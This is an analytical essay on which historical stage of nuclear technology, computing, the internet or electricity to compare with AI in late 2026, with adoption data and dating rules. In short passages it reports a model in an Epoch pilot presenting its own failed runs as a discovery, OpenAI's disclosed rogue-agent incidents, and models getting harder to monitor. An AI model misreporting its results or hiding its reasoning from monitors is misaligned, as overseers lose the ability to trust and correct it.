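# Choosing which historical stage of a technology to compare with AI today

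## What it means to compare AI with a technology at a given date

People who argue about policy for artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from an older technology, usually nuclear technology, the internet or biotechnology. The lessons they draw depend on the year they have in mind. In 1946, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and governments were debating whether to hand the whole field of nuclear technology to an international authority. Comparing AI with nuclear technology at that date suggests a sweeping international bargain. By 1970, five states had tested the bomb and a treaty to keep it from others had just come into force, so a comparison with that year suggests inspections and limits on further spread.

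Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison is now everywhere in official speeches, policy debate and the press. Her examples refer to stages of nuclear history that span a quarter of a century. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international rules look instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, or to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

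### What a policy analogy does

An argument by analogy has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out in three lines:

1. Two things, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Something else, Q, is true of S.
3. So one may expect Q, or a close counterpart of it, to be true of T as well.

The premises give the conclusion some support but don't guarantee it, and the amount of support varies enormously from case to case. In AI policy, T is AI and S is a precedent, meaning an older technology and the history of how people governed it. Q may be an outcome, such as an arms race, or a rule that worked and that someone now wants to copy. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) describes the second kind of inference as routine in government, where officials infer that a measure that succeeded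 in one place will succeed in another. Sometimes the measure fails in the new place. One of the article's examples is California, which tried to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller school classes, but its policy set off effects that worked against it.

A long list of similarities is not enough to support an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse's later distinction between horizontal and vertical relations helps explain why this argument is so weak. Horizontal relations match a feature of one thing with a feature of the other, such as the Earth's moon with Jupiter's moons. Vertical relations connect the features within one thing, as when one of them causes another. Reid had many horizontal matches but almost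 no account of why a planet with a moon should have life. A policy analogy fails in the same way when the features that AI shares with the precedent had little to do with how the precedent turned out.

Weak analogies can still persuade. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's foreign policy decision, with or without a historical analogy to justify it. Agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy. Other reasoned justifications worked about as well, and the experiments didn't test analogies about technology. The paper also cites the historian Ernest May's 1973 finding that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. For someone comparing AI with nuclear technology,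 the first year to come to mind is probably 1945.

### A precedent is a series of stages

The S in the argument must be a technology at a given date. Its stage is its state at that date: what it could do, who had it, how widely people used it, what harm they knew of and what rules existed. Changing the date changes both premises, because the technology then shares different features with AI and has a different Q to extend to AI.

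An author may compare AI today with several stages of the same technology. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. His reason is that the American company Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and China had nothing comparable. He compares the danger of a clash over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He draws his remedies from the non-proliferation regime of the late 1960s and the arms control talks of the 1970s.

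Ferguson draws on the 1940s to describe the problem and on the 1970s for the solution, and he recognizes the difficulty in this. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, so the agreements of the 1970s depended on a parity that did not exist in the 1940s. He replies that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. That may well be right, but the argument rests on China's position in 2026, not on the history of the 1970s.

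Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology can also overlook the gap between two dates. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that people who speak of AI's "Oppenheimer moment" are thinking of the 1940s, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate in May 2023 as a precedent for regulating AI. The IAEA was founded more than ten years after the war ended. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, adds that several people involved in the early nuclear age did not believe they could stop the weapons from spreading, and that it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders that they had to. Treating the agency as a prompt response to the bomb leaves out the decade of greatest uncertainty.

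The date also affects which technology to use as a precedent. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the choice depends on AI's characteristics. If AI threatens serious and broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored, a governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better model, and if AI is easy to get but dangerous, genetic engineering is. Any of these conditions can change from one year to another. A capability that only a few companies can afford today may be cheap in three years, and a different precedent will then fit, even if the original choice was right at the time.

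The comparison also needs a date for AI. AI's present maturity is the stage it has reached at the time of the comparison. Its expected endpoint is the state people forecast it will reach. For some writers that endpoint is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, for instance, compares the possible arrival of superintelligence to the first atomic test in July 1945. For others the endpoint is AI as a mature general-purpose technology that, like electricity, is used across the whole economy and keeps improving. The main dispute in this area is whether the present or the endpoint should determine the date. A related term, frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule written for the frontier of 2023 describes models that are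 now ordinary.

### Which nuclear years researchers have used

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of how researchers handle this. It reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included works whose main aim was insight into AI's risks or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which she includes Cold War rivalry more broadly. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations, and works that only propose extending existing law to particular uses, such as AI-enabled weapons. The review gives a good account of how people who take the nuclear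 precedent seriously use it, but it cannot show whether nuclear history is a better guide than the history of the internet or aviation.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, and each leans on its own part of the nuclear past.

The first is the early development and governance of a transformative technology. People who make this comparison most often choose the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had built one. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret, which had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, since rivals would be close behind.

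The second area, international security and strategy, draws mostly on the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." In their version, states would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure.

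Works in the third area, international institutions and agreements, draw on the IAEA and arms control treaties, some from the 1980s and 1990s. Those in the fourth, domestic safety regulation, draw on nuclear power plant licensing, accident liability law and incident reporting, all of which presuppose a working industry.

Hatz also finds that the stage chosen for comparison has changed over time. Early studies in her sample often drew on the 1940s, the period of discovery and the first uncertain attempts at control. More recent ones frequently draw on later stages, including the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She tentatively suggests that this change follows AI's rapid development, and warns that the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it.

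The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Some early works on military AI already used Cold War strategy, and a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues goes back to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control. There is also a second explanation for the pattern. Hatz notes that the works on domestic regulation are fairly new and may have been written because the European Union's AI Act and the national AI safety institutes created a demand for practical advice. If so, researchers moved to later nuclear years partly because officials had begun to ask different questions, and the fitting date could have changed even if AI had not. Probably both AI and the officials' questions changed.

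Her warning holds either way, and Ferguson's comparison with the American atomic monopoly gives a sense of how fast AI is moving. That monopoly lasted four years, whereas Anthropic estimated, in a figure Ferguson cites, that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The model dates from April 2026, so the six-month mark passed in October. If a scholar began a careful study of AI's "1946" that spring, the comparison might be out of date before peer review was finished.

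The strength of the usual objections to the nuclear analogy depends on the date chosen for comparison. Critics say that private companies build AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. The first objection is strong against a comparison with 1946 but weaker against one with the later nuclear power industry, in which private operators ran plants under public licence. The second applies to comparisons with the years after August 1945, but not to a comparison with 1939, before the bombing.

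### How closely the date must fit

Hatz's central finding is that much of the work she reviewed uses nuclear history as a warning, as a vocabulary, or as a way to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, rather than as something to copy. These uses still work when the two technologies differ greatly. The date can therefore be less exact for some purposes than for others.

Copying a rule or an institution is the most demanding purpose for a comparison. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who wants such a treaty for AI has to show that the leading AI powers stand in a similar relation, or say what would take its place. Someone who wants to copy the IAEA has a similar burden, because its inspectors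 can account for nuclear material because it is physical and hard to make. Several works in the review propose counting advanced chips instead, but concede that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. A difference of a few years can matter for this purpose, because the conditions that made a rule workable may not have existed shortly before.

When a historical comparison is meant as a warning, AI needs to share only the mechanism that caused the trouble. On Boudreaux's reading, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a device to preserve American dominance. The lesson that rivals will distrust a plan that locks in one country's lead requires a leader and a rival, so it would hold in many years besides 1946. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) claims even less similarity. It recalls how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical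 data while governments were making policy, but it disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share those industries' motives or path. A reader can accept this warning without deciding whether AI today corresponds to tobacco in 1953 or in 1994.

Borrowing a concept requires even less similarity between the two situations, since a concept such as deterrence can help to state exactly how they differ. But concepts bring assumptions with them. Deterrence assumes an opponent who can hit back, which was not the case in 1946. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, argues that comparisons with institutions such as the IAEA or CERN, the European physics laboratory, also bring in unstated assumptions about which of AI's problems need global governance and whether a new body is feasible.

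A comparison meant only to widen the range of options hardly needs to match AI's present stage. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and that is enough to justify proposing it for AI. Claiming that such a proposal could succeed now requires a closer match. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study is among the 43, attribute the hearing that radical plans received between 1944 and 1951 to the spectacular impact of the bomb and a sense of international crisis. Whether AI has produced anything comparable depends on its present maturity, and a writer who moves from "people once considered this" to "governments should adopt this" has to meet this stricter standard.

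### The steps in order

The purpose of the comparison decides which features have to match, so it comes before any search for a year.

1. Name the decision that someone has to make about AI, and what the precedent is supposed to contribute to it.
2. Find where AI stands now on the features that bear on that decision.
3. Line up the two timelines, and say by what rule a year of the precedent corresponds to the present.
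4. Read the precedent as it was at that date, without the knowledge and the institutions that came later.
5. Try another defensible date and see whether the conclusion survives.

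## Naming the decision and finding where AI stands now

An official deciding on export controls for advanced chips needs to know who can build the most capable AI, how far ahead they are, and whether their rivals depend on parts that the controls could withhold. The number of chatbot users makes almost no difference to her decision. It matters to a legislator drafting a product liability law, because users are the people who may get hurt. He also needs to know what injuries have been recorded and have some idea of whether the companies could pay for them. An economist forecasting productivity can ignore most of this and look at how far firms have reorganized their work around AI.

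These three people may well pick different years from the same precedent, such as electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recounts the economic historian Paul David's finding that electric power took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. Twenty years after Edison's station opened, someone worried about electric shocks would have found electricity already in wide use, but someone measuring output would have found the results disappointing.

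It helps to write the decision as a choice between specific options and to name who must choose. For example, "Should the US Commerce Department require a licence to export this class of chip next year?" points to several features to look for in a historical stage, while "How should governments regulate AI?" is too broad to point to any.

### Known, unclear and presumed

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught at Harvard's Kennedy School, set out a method for this kind of work in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book about how American officials use and misuse history. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), they complained that debate in Washington tended to jump straight to remedies.

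Their remedy is to write lists. Staff first list what the decision-maker knows about the present situation, what is unclear, and what everyone is presuming. When somebody brings up a historical parallel, they also list the similarities and differences between then and now. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) turns the lists into five questions for managers. May added a rule of thumb that people should keep talking if they cannot name at least three similarities and three differences.

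The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary for military planners, stresses that planners use the lists to work out what the problem is before they ask what to do. Starting from the decision is compatible with this, because naming a decision settles which question to answer without choosing an answer. Without a question, the lists would never end, since people know an enormous number of things about AI.

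Ferguson's comparison of 2026 with the American atomic monopoly is a fair test case, with chip export controls as the decision. In the spring of 2026, officials knew that Anthropic had built Mythos and that China had nothing comparable. It was unclear how much of that gap came from chips and how much from skill. Supporters of controls presumed that the lead would last long enough for the controls to matter. Anthropic's estimate of how soon others would catch up was also a presumption, however well informed.

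In both cases, one country led, the capability had military value, and a rival was trying to catch up. But in the AI case, a company owned the model, the expected delay was months instead of years, and ordinary customers were already using other AI models every day. The comparison passes May's test because it has three likenesses and three differences.

The test is easy to pass, though. Thomas Reid's argument that other planets may be inhabited would have passed it too. The list should include only likenesses and differences that could change the decision. For export controls, the length of the delay probably matters most, because controls that take effect after a year do little to protect a six-month lead.

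Donato also highlights what the book calls Alexander's question: what new evidence would change a presumption? The question is useful for deciding which stage AI is in because a stage can end suddenly, as the American atomic monopoly did with the first Soviet test. Anyone who places AI in the monopoly years should say in advance what would count as the equivalent of that test, perhaps a Chinese model that matches Mythos at finding software flaws.

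There is little evidence that the method works. Neustadt and May's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers were considering a surprise air strike on Cuba. Someone compared it to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped to turn Kennedy against the strike. The advisers dropped other parallels, with the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade, as less instructive. Pearl Harbor had little in common with Cuba in 1962 except the feature that mattered to the choice, the morality of striking without warning. But nobody in the room was following a written method, as Neustadt and May published theirs about 25 years later, and Donato says it would be simplistic to credit history with defusing the crisis. The better argument for the lists is that they take very little effort and can catch plain errors. Donato suggests that a list of similarities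 and differences between Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 might have shown why tactics that had worked in one country could fail in the other.

### What the stage models measure

An analyst can supplement what is known about AI's current maturity with a model of how technologies develop. The several available models place AI at different stages because they measure different things.

The philosopher James Moor divides the life of a technology into introduction, permeation and power. He set out the model in a 2005 essay that later appeared in a book as Moor (2009), *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, explains the three stages. At introduction, a few expensive devices exist, mostly in laboratories, and people regard them as curiosities. During permeation, the devices become standard, costs fall and more people use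 them. In the power stage, the technology is cheap and widely used, and it affects many people who never chose it. Moor argued that ethical problems multiply as a technology moves through these stages, because more users and more uses create more situations in which something can go wrong.

Moor's model measures how far a technology has entered society. By that measure, chatbots are in the power stage or very close to it. Brey thinks Moor left out the research and development stage, which comes before introduction. At that stage, no applications exist and any judgement about them is partly guesswork. Brey's example in 2012 was nanorobots.

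AI is at both ends of this extended model. Hundreds of millions of people use the AI models already on sale, while those that companies are still training belong to research and development. A rule about what a company must do before it releases a new model concerns the models still in development, however many people use the old ones. Some things about a technology can be known before its release. Brey notes that people knew early on that nuclear power, whatever form it took, would produce radioactive waste.

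Narayanan and Kapoor use a different division. In their terms, invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is making products from them. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. Narayanan lists different evidence for each stage in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) measure methods. For products, he recommends uplift studies, which test whether professionals do better work with the tool than without it. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators show whether organisations have adapted.

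Mixing these up leads to mistakes about the date. In 2023 the model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, and people read this evidence about invention as evidence about diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score is remarkably weak evidence of whether AI can practise law, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

According to a review of their work, published on the law site Jotwell, the two count most AI advances so far as invention and a few as innovation, and they consider diffusion still distant. Calling diffusion distant makes sense, even though AI already has many users, if diffusion includes the kind of reorganisation that factories went through when they adopted electricity. They also predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, but an analyst can use their stages without accepting that forecast.

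For productivity questions, *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) offers a finer scale of augmentation, automation and reconstruction. In augmentation, people use AI for single tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, without changing the workflow. In reconstruction, organisations redesign the workflow itself, and their structure changes only at this stage. An organisation can be in several stages at once, but the paper places most present use in augmentation. An economist would therefore compare AI today with electricity before new factories were designed around it, however many subscribers AI has.

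Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Better Future through AI*, built their model from two precedents, computing and the web. They found the same four phases in each:

| Phase | Computing | Web | What they expected for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | open architecture of the IBM PC, 1981 | HTML | systems that work together |
| Usability | graphical interfaces, from the Macintosh of 1984 | style sheets | use by non-experts |
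| Consumerization | iPhone, 2007, and app stores | social networks | applications built by consumers |
| Foundationalization | cloud computing | digital economy | an economy based on AI |

In 2019, Miikkulainen and colleagues judged that AI had not yet entered the first phase, standardization. They thought it resembled computing in the 1970s or the web in the early 1990s, with scattered successes that only experts could understand. That was reasonable then, but hundreds of millions of non-experts now use AI, and many of them build small applications with it, which belongs to the third phase. The first phase is still unfinished. It includes "standards of trust", meaning ways to certify that a system is fair and safe and can detect its own limits, and nobody has settled those. AI has gone through the phases out of order, which a model with a single sequence of phases cannot show.

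Their advice also depended on their choice of precedents. All four worked for Cognizant, which sells information technology services. For the consumer phase, they recommended that governments watch and learn, and put off regulation until it became absolutely necessary, because early rules might have stifled YouTube and Facebook. Someone who had built the phases from the history of medicines or aircraft would probably have given different advice for the same phase.

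*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI by which human task each technology automates, what kind of access it opens up, how widely, and how fast, rather than placing them on a single sequence of phases. It usefully separates access to research, production and use. According to the paper, AI has so far opened up only use. Because a technology can be widely used while very few people are able to make it, a profile of AI needs separate scales for these kinds of access.

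### AI on six scales in December 2026

Capability is the hardest of the six to judge. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic also reported a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a professional would. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes the gain as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

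AI looks less advanced when it is tested on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades them as it would grade an employee. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would still have sent every piece of work back. In one pilot experiment, a model set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard.

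That result somewhat understates AI's progress. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the test because a model had become good enough at it, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will always show AI falling short on the rest. AI's capability is at a late stage on well-defined problems with checkable answers and at an earlier stage on whole jobs that call for judgement.

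AI looks like a mature technology if one counts its users, but less so if one measures how much they use it. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 62% of people in the United States said in May 2026 that they use generative AI. Nearly 90% of those users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, so daily users make up roughly 15% of the population. The lab also collects surveys of senior executives in seven countries. On net, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, and firms in most of the countries expect their use of generative AI to fall. How this compares with the early years of the personal computer depends on which event is counted as the start.

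Ownership and money place AI at a late stage. Private companies build it and sell it to the public, and some are among the most valuable in the world. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Prices are also falling, as Moor's model would predict. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, less than the version before it. But frontier models are still expensive for everyday use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, remark that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They therefore built their benchmark around 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and left out government and real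 estate. That choice suits someone tracking the frontier, but an economist studying the whole economy would need the omitted fields too.

The record of harm is growing but disputed. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* in Fortune. The same month eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging among other things that its chatbot had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI chose which cases to disclose, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a slower harm, substantial job losses in a few occupations such as copywriting and translation. None of these harms resembles Hiroshima in scale or in how obvious the cause was.

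The AI frontier has two, three or more actors, depending on where one draws the line. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By these scores, the frontier consists of two companies, and which one leads depends on the subject, since Anthropic's model does better at software engineering. By late November, Kan and colleagues were comparing newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with several from China. Nuclear states are much easier to count, because testing a bomb is a clear threshold.

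AI looks least mature in its regulation. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, described three major proposals before Congress, none of which had passed. The European Union has an AI Act, but a July 2026 amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The technical methods that rules would rely on are also unsettled. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

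Governments may intervene in AI even where no law on it exists. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* how the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, when officials learned of a way around the model's safeguards against misuse. An analyst who looks only at statutes would place AI at too early a stage, because officials already intervene, though without the settled procedure that a mature industry would expect.

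### Which scales count

No single year in a precedent's history can match all of this. That is true of computing even on the timeline that Miikkulainen and colleagues drew up to fit AI. Consumer access to AI today matches computing in 2007 or later, after the iPhone, but its common standards, including standards of trust, match computing before 1981. A year halfway between the two would be wrong on both measures.

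Averaging the scales doesn't help, since the average describes a technology that never existed. The decision has to do the selecting:

| Scale | AI in December 2026 | Export controls | Product liability | Productivity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | late for checkable problems, earlier for whole jobs | counts | counts | counts |
| Spread of use | late in numbers, early in depth | minor | counts | counts most |
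| Ownership and money | late | minor | counts | minor |
| Recorded harm | early to middle | minor | counts most | minor |
| Actors at the frontier | few, with no firm line | counts most | minor | minor |
| Rules in force | early | counts | counts | minor |

People can disagree with the table's entries. An export official might say that money matters more than the table suggests, because rich companies lobby and can buy chips through third countries. It helps to have that argument before anyone proposes a year, because once someone has, people tend to defend the scales that favour it.

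Even the scales that matter for a single decision sometimes place AI at different stages. In product liability, AI already has the users and money of a mature industry, but the courts have barely begun to establish what harm it does. The legislator can then split his question. He might use one year of a precedent to study how lawmakers dealt with a product that millions of people already relied on, and an earlier year to study how courts handled injuries before experts agreed on the cause. Both comparisons are sound as long as he keeps the answers separate. If he combines them, he has made a mixed-date comparison, which treats features from different years as if they had existed at the same time, and he will be drawing lessons from a situation that no earlier lawmaker faced.

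## Lining up two timelines

A matching rule determines which date in a precedent's history corresponds to AI now, and two reasonable rules can give dates 15 years apart. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to the general public, turned four in November 2026. The IBM personal computer (PC) turned four in 1985, so an analyst who matches by age would study that year. But about 62% of working-age Americans now use generative AI, and the PC probably didn't reach that share until around 2000, so an analyst who matches by level of use would study the PC around then instead.

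For the internet, the same two rules give dates only two or three years apart. It opened commercially in 1995, so it was four years old in 1999, and it reached about 60% of Americans in 2001 or 2002.

Other analysts line up the timelines by a similar event or situation rather than by age or use, as Ferguson does when he compares the present with the American atomic monopoly. Each rule depends on an assumption about whether time, the number of users, or a particular circumstance drives the outcome. The right rule for a decision is the one whose assumption holds in that case.

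### Equal age

To match by equal age, an analyst picks a starting date for each technology and compares the two after the same number of years. This makes sense when the change she is studying takes about as long for both technologies. For example, firms have to retrain their staff and courts have to hear cases, and neither happens much faster when a product is popular. Equal age is also the natural rule for comparing how fast technologies have spread.

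The best-known comparison of this kind is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In August 2024 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online and analysed 4,682 responses, weighted to match the working-age population. They modelled their questions on those the US Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984. One of the bureau's questions was "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The survey defined generative AI, named a few products, and then asked the same question about it.

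They counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. For the PC, this was the IBM PC, released in August 1981, which sold more than a million units. For AI, it was ChatGPT, released in November 2022, the first generative AI product that eventually sold a million subscriptions. The internet has no single product to count from, so they chose April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its network backbone and commercial traffic could flow freely.

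Measured from these dates, AI adoption was far ahead of internet and PC adoption. After about two years, 39.4% of the people surveyed used AI, compared with about 20% for the internet. The PC had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point for which figures exist. Harvard Gazette (2024) called AI's uptake "significantly faster" than that of either earlier technology.

The internet's deficit is partly due to its early figures covering people of all ages, including small children and the very old, whereas the AI figure covers only people of working age. Correcting for this would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. More importantly, AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. Among employed people, 28% used generative AI at work after two years, and 25% used a computer at work after three.

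Even that small difference depends on the version of the data. In a February 2025 revision based on more than 10,000 responses, Bick and colleagues judged that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in a journal in 2026, they judged that it had spread faster. In their current data series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, use in the third quarter of 2024 is 44.6%, about five points above the figure they first published for August. In a companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, use at work in that quarter is 33.3%, compared with 28% in the first paper, a revision larger than the original three-point gap between AI and the PC. By the second quarter of 2026, use had risen to 61.8% overall and 45.2% at work.

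### Moving the starting date

A second paper, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), uses the same survey for AI but reaches a different answer about the internet. It divides the early life of a technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and counts years from the first usable product. It starts the PC count in 1977, when the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale, and the AI count in February 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Its mass standards are the IBM PC and ChatGPT, each of which arrived about four years after the first usable product.

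By this count, AI was seven years old in the second quarter of 2026, when 45% of employed Americans used it for their jobs. The figure for the internet was 42% in both 2001 and 2003, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has reached about the same level as the internet had at that age.

The two papers also differ in that the first compares any use and the second compares use at work. The middle column of the table removes that difference by applying the first paper's starting dates to the second paper's figures.

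| | Bick and colleagues, 2024 | Same starting dates, figures for use at work | Esposito and Zhang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI counted from | ChatGPT, 2022 | ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-2, 2019 |
| PC counted from | IBM PC, 1981 | IBM PC, 1981 | first PCs, 1977 |
| Internet counted from | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| Measure | any use | use at work | use at work |
| AI | 39.4% after 2 years | 45% after 3½ years | 45% after 7 years |
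| Internet | about 20% after 2 years | between 16% and 26% after 3½ years | 42% after 7 years |
| PC | 20% after 3 years | 25% after 3 years | 25% after 7 years |

In the middle column, AI's share of workers is about twice the internet's, and in the last column the two are nearly level. Both columns use the same survey figure of 45% for AI, and only the starting date has changed.

The comparison with the PC doesn't change. AI has 45% to the PC's 25% in both columns, because Esposito and Zhang moved the PC's start back by four years and AI's by almost as much. AI's lead over the internet disappeared because they moved AI's start back but left the internet's at 1995.

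People could use the internet before 1995. Mosaic, the first widely popular graphical web browser, came out in 1993 and is at least as good a candidate for a first usable product as GPT-2. In 2000, seven years after Mosaic, 26% of employed Americans used the internet at work. If the internet's timeline starts with Mosaic, AI is again well ahead of it.

So both starting dates must mark the same kind of event, such as the first product the public could buy or the first to sell a million units. If they do, switching to a different event often changes the result only slightly, as it did for the PC.

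This rule is hard to follow because people disagree about what kind of event something was. GPT-2 was a model for researchers and programmers to download, and OpenAI didn't sell it to the public, whereas the Apple II was a finished product sold in shops. If the test is whether an ordinary person could get and use the product, the Apple II's counterpart is arguably ChatGPT. The million-sales test is clearer, but the Apple II also went on to sell millions, so if Bick and colleagues applied the test literally, they would date the PC from 1977 too.

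Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, counting from the opening of Edison's power station in 1882, but only about 25 years counting from the Niagara Falls power line in 1896. Esposito and Zhang class the station as a breakthrough and the power line as the first usable product. Their breakthrough for AI is AlexNet, an image-recognition program of November 2012. Someone who says that electricity took 40 years and AI has had only four is counting electricity from its breakthrough and AI from its mass-market product. AI has had 14 years since its breakthrough.

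### A forecast reworked

Forecasts by equal age are especially sensitive to the starting date, because any error in it shifts the forecast by the same number of years. In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, published a note on how long information and communications technology (ICT) took to raise productivity in the United States. According to Lichtenberg's summary in Fortune, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (2026), ICT was a slight drag on productivity for four years. Its benefits became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12 at roughly 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth. Lichtenberg adds that if the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the launch of the PC in 1981, the payoff for AI should arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

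The calculation behind such a forecast is short:

forecast year = AI's start + (year of the outcome in the precedent − precedent's start)

If the PC's timeline starts in 1981, its gains come in 1989 and its peak in 1993. The table gives the forecast for each pair of starting dates discussed above.

| AI's start | PC's start | Years to gains and to peak | Gains | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | IBM PC, 1981 | 8 and 12 | 2030 | 2034 |
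| GPT-2, 2019 | IBM PC, 1981 | 8 and 12 | 2027 | 2031 |
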